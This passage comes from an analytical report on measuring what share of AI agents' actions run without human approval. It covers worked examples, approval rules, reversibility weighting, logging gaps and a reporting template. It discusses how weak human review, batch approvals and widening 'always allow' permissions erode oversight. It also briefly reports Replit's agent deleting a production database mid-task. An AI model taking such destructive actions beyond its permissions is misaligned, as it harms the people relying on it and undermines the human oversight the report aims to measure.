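| Per-action approval only | 10,000 − 6,000 = 4,000 (40%) | 1,000 − 100 = 900 (90%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Also per-task sign-off | 4,000 − 2,000 = 2,000 (20%) | 900 − 200 = 700 (70%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Also batch approval | 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 (10%) | 700 − 500 = 200 (20%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
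| Also standing authorization | 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 (0%) | 200 − 200 = 0 (0%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

People approve code fixes one action at a time, and these fixes make up 60% of the agents' actions but only 10% of their tasks. The retailer could therefore accurately report that people approve 60% of its agents' actions one by one, while a critic using the same log and approval rule could accurately report that 90% of the tasks run without such approval.

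Refunds are the opposite, with many tasks and few actions. Counting batch approval as approval therefore lowers the share of autonomous tasks by 50 percentage points but the share of autonomous actions by only 10. How much batches appear to matter at this retailer depends heavily on whether one counts tasks or actions.

### If most approvals are not real decisions

The counts so far treat every approval click by a programmer as a real decision. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If we borrow that figure and assume that 14% of the per-action approvals were real decisions, 840 of the 6,000 approved actions would still count as human-approved and the other 5,160 would count as autonomous. Under the rule that accepts only per-action approval, the autonomous share would rise from 40% to 91.6%.

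The 14% is an assumption, because a catch rate doesn't directly measure how many approvals were real decisions. If *r* is the share that were, the autonomous share of actions in this log is 100% − 60% × *r*. Hossain and colleagues found catch rates from 45% to about 76%, depending on the screen. Using those as equally rough estimates of *r* would put the autonomous share anywhere from 73% down to 55%. A new approval screen could therefore affect the result more than a change in what the agents are allowed to do.

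Practically 100% of tasks would count as autonomous if the real decisions were scattered at random. If some programmers read everything and the others read nothing, 14 of the 100 fixes would keep full approval, and the autonomous share would be 98.6%.

Discounting only the per-action approvals also has an odd effect under the wider rules. When all four forms of approval count, it raises the autonomous share from zero to 51.6%, all of it code fixes, the only workflow in which somebody was asked about every action. The email rule still counts as approval for every reply, although nobody looked at any of them. A measurer who discounts one form of approval needs to test the others too.

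### Counting dollars

A finance director may care less about how many actions ran alone than about how much money they moved. In this log, only refunds move money. At $100 each, the 500 refunds come to $50,000.

| What counts as human approval | Money moved autonomously | Share of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval only | $50,000 | 100% |
| Also per-task sign-off | $50,000 | 100% |
| Also batch approval | $0 | 0% |
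| Also standing authorization | $0 | 0% |

The result depends on ten clicks that each released $5,000. If the clerk's screen had shown only a total, those clicks would not count as approval of the individual refunds, and the share would be 100% even under the rule that accepts batch approval.

Weighting actions by dollars avoids having to invent weights. But 9,500 of the 10,000 actions then get zero weight, including any code fix that broke the checkout page and any email that promised a customer a discount. A single large payment can also dominate the total. If an accountant had individually approved one supplier's invoice for $50,000 that month, the result would have been 50% instead of 100%, even though the agents had done the same work.

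### Weighting by what can be undone

Reversibility gives weight to actions that have consequences but move no money. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. For the invented log, suppose each code fix contains 45 reads and 15 file edits, each report nine reads and one saved file, each refund one look-up and one payment, and each email reply four reads and one sent message. The actions would probably fall into the classes like this:

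| Class | Suggested policy | Actions in the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Act alone | 7,600 reads |
| R1, restorable | Act, then notify | 1,700 edited or saved files, if the earlier versions are kept |
| R2, compensable at a known cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | None |
| R3, hard to recover | Ask for each action | 500 payments, since customers would have to send the money back |
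| R4, irreversible | Never act alone | 200 sent emails |

The retailer does almost the reverse. Its programmers approve reads and edits that can be undone one at a time, its clerk releases payments in batches of fifty, and its emails go out unchecked.

Emails are in the top class because Waghmare and Sufi treat any content deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action was also an email to a customer. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to recover from mistakes on screen, has nearly the opposite order. It treats completed financial settlements as irreversible but says a cancellation message can offset an erroneous notification.

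Both positions are reasonable. A bank transfer may be final, and a second email often corrects the first. But the correction can't undo what the reader has already done in response to the first email. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it.

The classes have no numeric weights, so anyone calculating a weighted share has to choose them. For example, two scales could both assign 0 to a read and 1 to a file change. One could then assign 3 to a payment and 10 to an email, while the other reverses those two weights.

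| What counts as human approval | All changes weighted equally | Email 10, payment 3 | Payment 10, email 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval only | 37.5% | 71.2% | 79.5% |
| Also per-task sign-off | 29.2% | 67.3% | 76.7% |
| Also batch approval | 8.3% | 38.5% | 8.2% |
| Also standing authorization | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With batches accepted, for example, the emails are the only autonomous changes. They contribute 2,000 of a total weight of 5,200 (38.5%) if each email weighs 10, and 600 of 7,300 (8.2%) if each weighs 3. Counting only irreversible actions would give 100% under the first scheme and 0% under the second, with the same log and approval rule.

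Reversibility also differs from harm. Sending an apology with a spelling mistake is as irreversible as leaking a customer database but far less harmful, and Waghmare and Sufi don't offer their classes as a substitute for judging severity. Anthropic combined the two when it graded flagged sessions from 0 to 10, so the apology would score very low. On its scale, 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

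Whether an action can be undone may also depend on what happens afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi tested file recovery after a second person had edited the agent's version of a file. Restoring the saved copy erased that person's work every time. They also closed browser tabs containing unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored the text in a plain form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. The retailer's 1,700 file changes are restorable only until someone does further work on the files, so their proper weight could rise quickly.

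Published data isn't yet enough to calculate a weighted share for real agents. In Anthropic's February figures, 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop and 0.8% were irreversible, but the figures don't show whether a human was involved in the irreversible calls. Those calls could all be among the 27% that had no visible human, or all among the 73%.

### Who sets the weights

Suppose the retailer's management accepts batch approval but finds the 38.5% autonomous share embarrassing. It could raise the weight of a code edit from 1 to 10, arguing that a bad edit can take down the website. The autonomous share would fall to 10.7%, because programmers approved every edit. Management could then lower the weight of an email from 10 to 1, since most replies only tell customers when a parcel will arrive, and the share would fall to 1.2%. Both changes have plausible reasons, but the agents would still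 be sending the same 200 emails without anyone looking at them.

A critic can also choose weights that push the share in the opposite direction. The best protection is for someone with no stake in the result to set the weights before anyone calculates the share.

Toolmakers already publish labels that could serve as weights. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, they can mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The MCP project (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls these labels hints and warns that "an untrusted server can lie". For instance, a tool marked read-only could delete the user's files. If reads are given zero weight, the weighted count would exclude that tool.

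Waghmare and Sufi compared such hints with their own draft labels for 481 tools and found that the two differed for 118. For 85 of these, the hint implied a more serious class than the draft label, often because the hints are coarse. But ten tools that they had labeled irreversible in the draft had hints that put them in the class with no effect.

The draft labels aren't a reliable standard either. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools and agreed with the draft on 75, or 50.7%. He put 67 in a higher class and six in a lower one, partly because he assumed that more outsiders might see the effects. For 139 of the tools, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches, so those labels might not count as human under a strict definition.

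Missing labels are a larger problem than false ones. Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 MCP tools and found that 26% had none. Under the standard, an unlabelled tool is treated as the riskiest kind, so a measurer who follows it would give such a tool a heavy weight, while one who skips unlabelled tools would give it none. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every field, and without that publisher the unlabelled share was 47%. Only 3.1% of the tools were labelled destructive.

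An outside scale is harder for a company to manipulate, because neither the toolmaker nor the company running the agent chooses the rating. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 tools and rated their stakes using O\*NET, a US database of occupations that scores the impact of decisions in each job from 0 to 100. Each tool gets the rating of the occupation it supports, and ratings above 75 count as high stakes. This method is less precise, because a tool for financial work gets the same rating whether it moves $5 or $5 million.

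Some proposals score a whole task instead. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1 that depends on the tools available for the task. The ratio is known before the agent starts, so it is useful for deciding how closely to watch the task. However, it describes only what the agent has the authority to do, and the agent may never use its most dangerous tool.

### Can people agree on what an action does?

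The evidence is better for labels than for weights. To prepare for the experiment on permission rules, Yan had three people independently label 120 MCP tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The labelers recorded what each tool can do (for example read, delete, send or spend), what sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects anyone besides the user.

The annotators agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that allows several labels per tool, was 0.88 for the type of action. Kappa was 0.89 for both data sensitivity and effects on others. Simulated reviewers agreed much less (0.52) when Turan asked whether actions were safe. The two exercises used different items, and Turan's involved no human reviewers, but it seems easier to agree that a tool spends money than to agree on how concerning that is.

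Yan then tested whether a model could do the labelling. Yan refined the instructions on 20 of the tools, then ran the model on the other 100 without changing the instructions further. The model matched the human consensus on the main action for 90.0% of these unseen tools, but on the complete set of action labels for only 69.0%. This difference matters for weighting because a tool might update an order and also email the customer, and a model that records only the main action, the update, would miss the email, which can't be undone.

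| Method, on all 120 tools | Main action correct | All action labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 90.0% | 72.5% |
| Searching for words such as "delete" | 78.3% | 43.3% |
| Broad read, write and administrator permissions | 75.8% | 16.7% |
| Copying the labels of the most similar tool | 45.8% | 43.3% |

(The model does slightly better here than on the unseen tools because the 120 include the 20 used to refine its instructions.)

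Yan had the model classify a selection of clear and difficult tools ten times each. The clear tools always got the same action label, but half of the difficult ones got different labels. Yan also simulated rules that forbade a whole category of action, and 14% of the tools in the forbidden category got through because the model had mislabeled them. (This figure is unrelated to the 14% assumed for approvals.) Sending the model's low-confidence answers to a person reduced the share only to 11%, because most of the mistakes were high-confidence answers.

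Errors of this kind don't average out in a log, because the label applies to the tool rather than to each action. All 500 of the retailer's payments go through one refund tool, so if the model mislabels that tool, all $50,000 in payments are left out of the consequential actions.

Disagreements may mostly concern minor actions. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), people checked 60 tools, and all five disagreements over whether a tool was destructive involved actions that the annotators considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Numerical scores are less settled. For *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), a model scored tools from 1 to 10 for the power they give an agent, and an independent rater came within two points of the model on 88% of a sample of 150. A two-point difference can change results, since raising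 the weight of a payment from 3 to 5 would lower the retailer's 38.5% to 32.3%.

The labels also come from tool descriptions, as Yan's annotators never ran the tools. A description can't show how earlier steps change what an action means. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the label "sends a file" is correct, but the action would violate the user's instruction.

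### Which choices moved the result most

The middle column below starts from the 40% and changes one choice at a time. The last column does the same for an otherwise identical retailer whose agents made only ten code fixes that month. Its log has 910 tasks and 4,600 actions.

| Choice | 100 code fixes | 10 code fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: count actions, accept only per-action approval | 40% | 87.0% |
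| Weight by money | 100% (+60.0) | 100% (+13.0) |
| Treat 14% of per-action approvals as real | 91.6% (+51.6) | 98.2% (+11.2) |
| Count tasks | 90% (+50.0) | 98.9% (+11.9) |
| Accept all four forms of approval | 0% (−40.0) | 0% (−87.0) |
| Weight by reversibility, payment 10 and email 3 | 79.5% (+39.5) | 97.5% (+10.5) |
| Weight by reversibility, email 10 and payment 3 | 71.2% (+31.2) | 96.1% (+9.1) |

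When the month includes 100 code fixes, weighting by money changes the result most, and the approval rule has the fourth-largest effect. If there are only ten, the approval rule changes the result by 87 percentage points, and nothing else changes it by more than 13. Code fixes are the only work in which each action is approved individually, so with only ten of them the starting figure is already close to 100%, and only a wider approval rule can change it much.

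Which choice matters most also depends on the starting point. If someone counts tasks in the original log, it is the approval rule, which can take the share from 90% to zero. If they count actions and already accept sign-offs and batches, switching to tasks adds only 10 points, while discounting the per-action approvals adds 51.6. The discount adds the same amount under all four rules, which is awkward because it depends on the number the retailer knows least about.

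The mix in the original log is closer to what AI companies see in their traffic. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and Stein found that it accounted for 90% of downloads of MCP servers, the programs that supply the tools. A bank or a shop may use agents for hardly any software engineering. The approval rule will probably matter more there than the choice between actions and tasks, unless staff approve some other long-running work one step at a time.

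## Reporting the figure and comparing it over time

A company's autonomous share can jump from one month to the next even if its units, approval rule and weights stay fixed, because a supplier may change the software the company's agents run on.

### A new default in August

Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had switched this off. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its automated review, the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed the start that day. Users who had pinned another default kept it, and auto mode stayed optional at first for Enterprise and API customers. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on the same three plans would also default to auto mode the next week.

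Suppose a programming team's agent makes 1,000 changes a month, 600 of them edits to project files and 400 of them shell commands. In July, a programmer approves each change. In September, the team uses auto mode. The automated reviewer checks the 400 commands and allows them all, but the 600 edits run unchecked because auto mode lets Anthropic's agent edit files inside the project folder freely.

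| What counts as approval | Autonomous share in July | Autonomous share in September |
|---|---|---|
| Only a human's look at the change | 0% | 100% |
| Also automated review | 0% | 60% |
| Also any standing rule or product setting | 0% | 0% |

The agent did the same work in both months. The first row rises because programmers stopped looking at the changes, so it measures supervision and doesn't measure the agent's abilities. Only the last rule keeps the series flat. Accepting automated review isn't enough, because the reviewer never sees the edits.

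Monthly figures can hide the break. If the whole team switched on August 14, the first row would show about 58% for August, because 18 of the month's 31 days fell from the 14th on. The chart would go from 0% to 58% to 100%, which looks like steady adoption. The measurer should split August at the change and start a separate series there.

Most real teams would see a smaller step, since a quarter of interactive sessions already began with prompts bypassed. Some programmers still check sensitive work by hand. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each tool call when a session touches live infrastructure. The remaining human approvals may therefore concern riskier actions than before, which makes refusal rates from before and after the switch hard to compare.

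Vorwerck also reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Vorwerck seems to count permission prompts as interruptions, whereas in Anthropic's February study an interruption meant a user stopping Claude. Removing prompts automatically lengthens the time between interruptions, so the ninefold increase doesn't show that Claude can do more alone.

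Anthropic could estimate the effect of the default by comparing plans. If the autonomous share rose by 60 points on Team plans and by 5 points on Enterprise plans over the same weeks, the new default probably caused about 55 points of the rise on Team plans. The comparison isn't perfect, because Enterprise customers could switch auto mode on themselves. A company with only one plan can continue its old series for a few months by recording which actions the old settings would have sent to a person.

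### Changes in the log

A software update can change the figure even when no one's behaviour or permissions have changed. Anthropic's *monitoring usage*, the guide to Claude Code's exportable log, says that versions before 2.1.216 recorded some technical failures of the permission prompt as refusals by the user. Later versions record them as automatic decisions, so a team's human refusal rate could fall on the day it updates. The guide also warns that a correction to another field makes charts "show a step down" after an upgrade.

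When a definition changes, the measurer should apply the old and new versions to the same log for at least three months and publish both figures. If the old version can no longer be applied, the measurer should report the periods before and after the change as separate series.

Without such an overlap, readers can only guess why a figure changed. The approval rate that Anthropic reported for permission prompts rose from 93% in March to 97% in August. Users may have become less careful, or some may have moved to auto mode in between, leaving a different group to answer the prompts. Anthropic didn't publish the dates or the group of users behind either number.

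### New users, harder tasks and old permissions

Growth can change the autonomous share even if nobody changes their habits, because it changes the mix of new and experienced users. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic. At the time, newcomers used full automatic approval about half as often as very experienced users. If a product had only experienced users, who used full automatic approval in 40% of sessions, and newcomers who used it in 20% then doubled the total number of sessions, the overall share would fall to 30%. Since August, newcomers on three plans have started in auto mode, so the same growth would now raise the autonomous share. Separate series for new and experienced users would show both effects.

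Harder work needs a fixed task mix. At the rates in Anthropic's February data, a company with equal numbers of calls on the simplest and the most complex tasks would have an autonomous share of 23% (the average of 13% and 33%). If complex tasks later supplied three-quarters of the calls, the share would be 28%. To remove this effect, the measurer calculates the share for each kind of task every month and combines the results with the original weights:

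*S*ₜ = Σ *w*ₖ *s*ₖ,ₜ

Here *s*ₖ,ₜ is the autonomous share for tasks of kind *k* in month *t*, and *w*ₖ is that kind's share of the work in the starting month. With both weights held at one half, the result stays at 23%.

OpenAI did something similar in September when it split its agents' success and intervention rates by how long each task would take a person. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. However, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the kinds of tasks included could change as agents take on work that is harder to judge. Fixed weights also go out of date. OpenAI's researchers now delegate much more technical support and monitoring than in January, so weights based on January's mix of tasks would count that work too little. The measurer can update the weights once a year and publish that year's figures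 under both the old and new weights.

The autonomous share can also rise because tasks grow longer, even if they are no harder. If a clerk approves the one payment in a task and the agent makes four other changes alone, 80% of the changes are autonomous. If an update leads the agent to make nine other changes alone instead of four, the share rises to 90%, although the clerk still approves every payment. Publishing the typical number of changes per task and a separate series for payments would show the cause.

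An agent's permissions tend to widen over time. Wang and colleagues found that "always allow" buttons and session-wide grants expand what an agent may do, while only two of the 21 systems they examined, Cursor and OpenClaw, supported any narrowing. Suppose an agent uses 100 kinds of command equally often, and its user clicks "always allow" for five more kinds each month. After a year, 60% of its commands run without human review, though the user never decided that 60% was acceptable. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database during a development task, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overly broad permissions.

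To track this kind of drift, the measurer should keep a separate series for actions that ran under rules more than, say, 90 days old. Companies can also make rules expire so that someone has to renew them.

### When the figure becomes a target

A manager with a target can lower the autonomous share without improving supervision. If batch approval counts as approval, the online retailer's only autonomous tasks are the agent's 200 email replies. A clerk who clicks "release all" once each working day, about twenty times a month, would cut the autonomous share from 20% to zero. The clerk may not read the emails, even if the screen shows each one in full and lets the clerk remove any of them.

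Merging actions can also lower the autonomous share. If an agent makes 1,000 changes with one command each and humans approve 400, its autonomous share is 60%. If it chains the 600 unapproved commands in groups of three, the log contains 200 unapproved actions and 400 approved ones, and the share falls to 33%. Counting a chain of commands as one action is otherwise a sensible rule, but it allows this manipulation.

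The manager can get the same 33% by adding prompts. If the software splits each of the 400 approved changes into three steps and requests approval for each, there are 1,200 approvals, while the number of unapproved changes stays at 600. This could make supervision worse, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. Wang and colleagues note that one request to reorganize a program's login code can already trigger dozens of prompts.

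Companies that sell agents and managers who have promised to automate a department have the opposite incentive. They can raise the share by switching prompts off.

Publishing the number of prompts per task, the average number of commands per line and the catch rate would expose most of these tricks. The person who calculates the figure should not also have to meet the target. Setting targets for outcomes, such as the amount lost to mistaken refunds, and reporting the autonomous share without a target would be better still.

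### What the log has to record

An outsider can check a figure only if the log contains the facts in the first column below. The *deployer* is the company that runs the agent, such as the lamp shop, and the *model provider* is the company whose model the agent uses.

| The log must record | What the model provider sees when a customer builds the agent | What the deployer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what approved: a person, a rule or a model | Only what the conversation contains | Everything, if its software keeps the three apart |
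| When the approval came | Only what the conversation contains | Yes |
| What the approver saw | Usually nothing | Only what it saves from the screen |
| What the approval covered | Only what the conversation contains | The text of the prompt, plan or rule, if it keeps old versions |
| Which task the action belonged to | No reliable link | Yes, if it numbers its tasks |

A provider can observe more of what happens in its own products than in other companies' products. A deployer can record nearly everything its own AI systems do, but only its own, so an industry-wide figure would require many deployers to publish results in the same form.

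Existing logs cover part of the list. For each permission decision in Claude Code, Anthropic records the time, an identifier for the tool call, the answer (yes or no) and its source. The source "config" covers the user's rules, company policy, the current mode, permissions granted earlier in the session and tools that are always allowed. The entry doesn't show which applied. In Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, "config" also covers automated review. Newer versions add the reviewer's verdict, but a company on an older version can't separate automated review from ordinary rules.

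OpenAI's Codex has a similar log. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), the log records the session's approval policy once, at the start, and whether each decision came from the settings or the user.

The same click can also produce different records. Suppose the programmer chose "don't ask again" and the tests then ran 199 more times. Claude Code's interactive version would record one decision by the user and 199 by "config". When another program runs Claude Code through Anthropic's software kit, all 200 can appear as decisions by the user. A company that moved this work from the interactive version to the kit could therefore see its apparent human approval rate rise from 0.5% to 100%. An analyst who used only the log entries for completed tool calls would find 100% acceptance in either case, because refused calls never get such an entry.

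What the approver saw is the hardest item to recover. By default, Claude Code's log omits the text of commands, so it may show that someone approved a shell command at 14:02 but not what the command was. Leaving the text out is sensible because commands and messages can contain passwords or customers' data. A deployer could keep the full text for a random sample and restrict access to it. A beta feature can also record how long Claude Code waited for each decision.

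Linking actions to tasks also takes some work. Claude Code labels every action with the identifier of the prompt that led to it, but a task may take several prompts, and the log includes prompts on turns that Claude Code starts by itself. The lamp shop would do better to attach its own complaint number to every action.

### A reporting template

The template below fits on half a page. The example uses the lamp shop's refunds in March, before the manager raised the limit.

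| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| Period, and any change in product or definition | March; no changes. A new series starts in April, with a higher limit and immediate payments |
| Unit and total | 400 refunds |
| Approval rule | A person saw the facts of the case and could refuse it before payment |
| Autonomous share | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| What let the autonomous actions run | A rule that settled the outcome: 100. The agent's judgment within the $50 limit: 280. Automated review: 0 |
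| Human approvals and their catch rate | 20, each approved separately; catch rate unknown |
| Other chances to intervene | A clerk read the evening payment list and could remove a refund |
| Who counted, and from what | The manager, from the agent's log and the bank's records |

The same questions improve a headline. One version of the headline on Udinmwen's article was "AI agents now finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help". It leaves out whose agents and tasks these were, and "multi-hour" could mean the time the agents ran. A better version would be:

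*OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October*

The first paragraph could then explain that this is OpenAI's estimate, that the hours are a person's, and that the other 54% isn't the share with human involvement.

### Four figures or one

Most companies should publish four figures under one approval rule. For the online retailer, the rule could accept any approval where a person could see the facts and refuse the individual case.

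| Figure | Online retailer |
|---|---|
| Changes that no human approved | 200 of 2,400 (8%) |
| Tasks that no human approved | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Hard-to-undo actions that no human approved | 200 of 700 (29%) |
| Catch rate of the human approvals | Unknown until tested |

All three shares come from the same 200 emails. The first helps set permissions, and the second is closer to what customers experience. The third keeps thousands of harmless file edits from hiding the actions the retailer can't take back. Without the catch rate, a reader can't tell how much protection the approvals gave.

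There is still a good case for reporting a single number. People remember one figure, a board can follow it from quarter to quarter, and a company that publishes four figures can quote whichever looks best. A regulator that wants to set a threshold also has to choose which measure to apply it to.

A report with room for only one figure should give the share of hard-to-undo actions that no human approved. Merging routine edits or adding prompts for reading files doesn't affect this share. It does depend on which actions count as hard to undo, so a list of those actions has to appear beside it. For example, if the retailer decided that emails can be undone by sending a correction, its 29% would become zero, because the clerk approved all 500 payments.

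### Whether delegation helps the people who delegate

None of these figures measures whether people are better off for handing over the work. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, the AI researcher David Krueger objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from those that disempower them. He argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered in an important sense, and many would welcome the help.

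The lamp shop's figure would be 95% whether the clerk now has time for difficult complaints or has forgotten how to judge a broken lamp. Krueger suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. He also suggests that people may be more disempowered if they are less able to predict a system's behavior. The manager could track this by asking the clerk to predict the agent's decision in twenty cases and repeating the exercise a year later.

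Interviews also have weaknesses. A manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that employees see auto mode as "a weight off their shoulders", but he was speaking for his colleagues in an article published by the company that sells auto mode. People may also misjudge how much control they have. In Yan's experiment, the group that blocked the least overreach felt about as much in control as the other groups.
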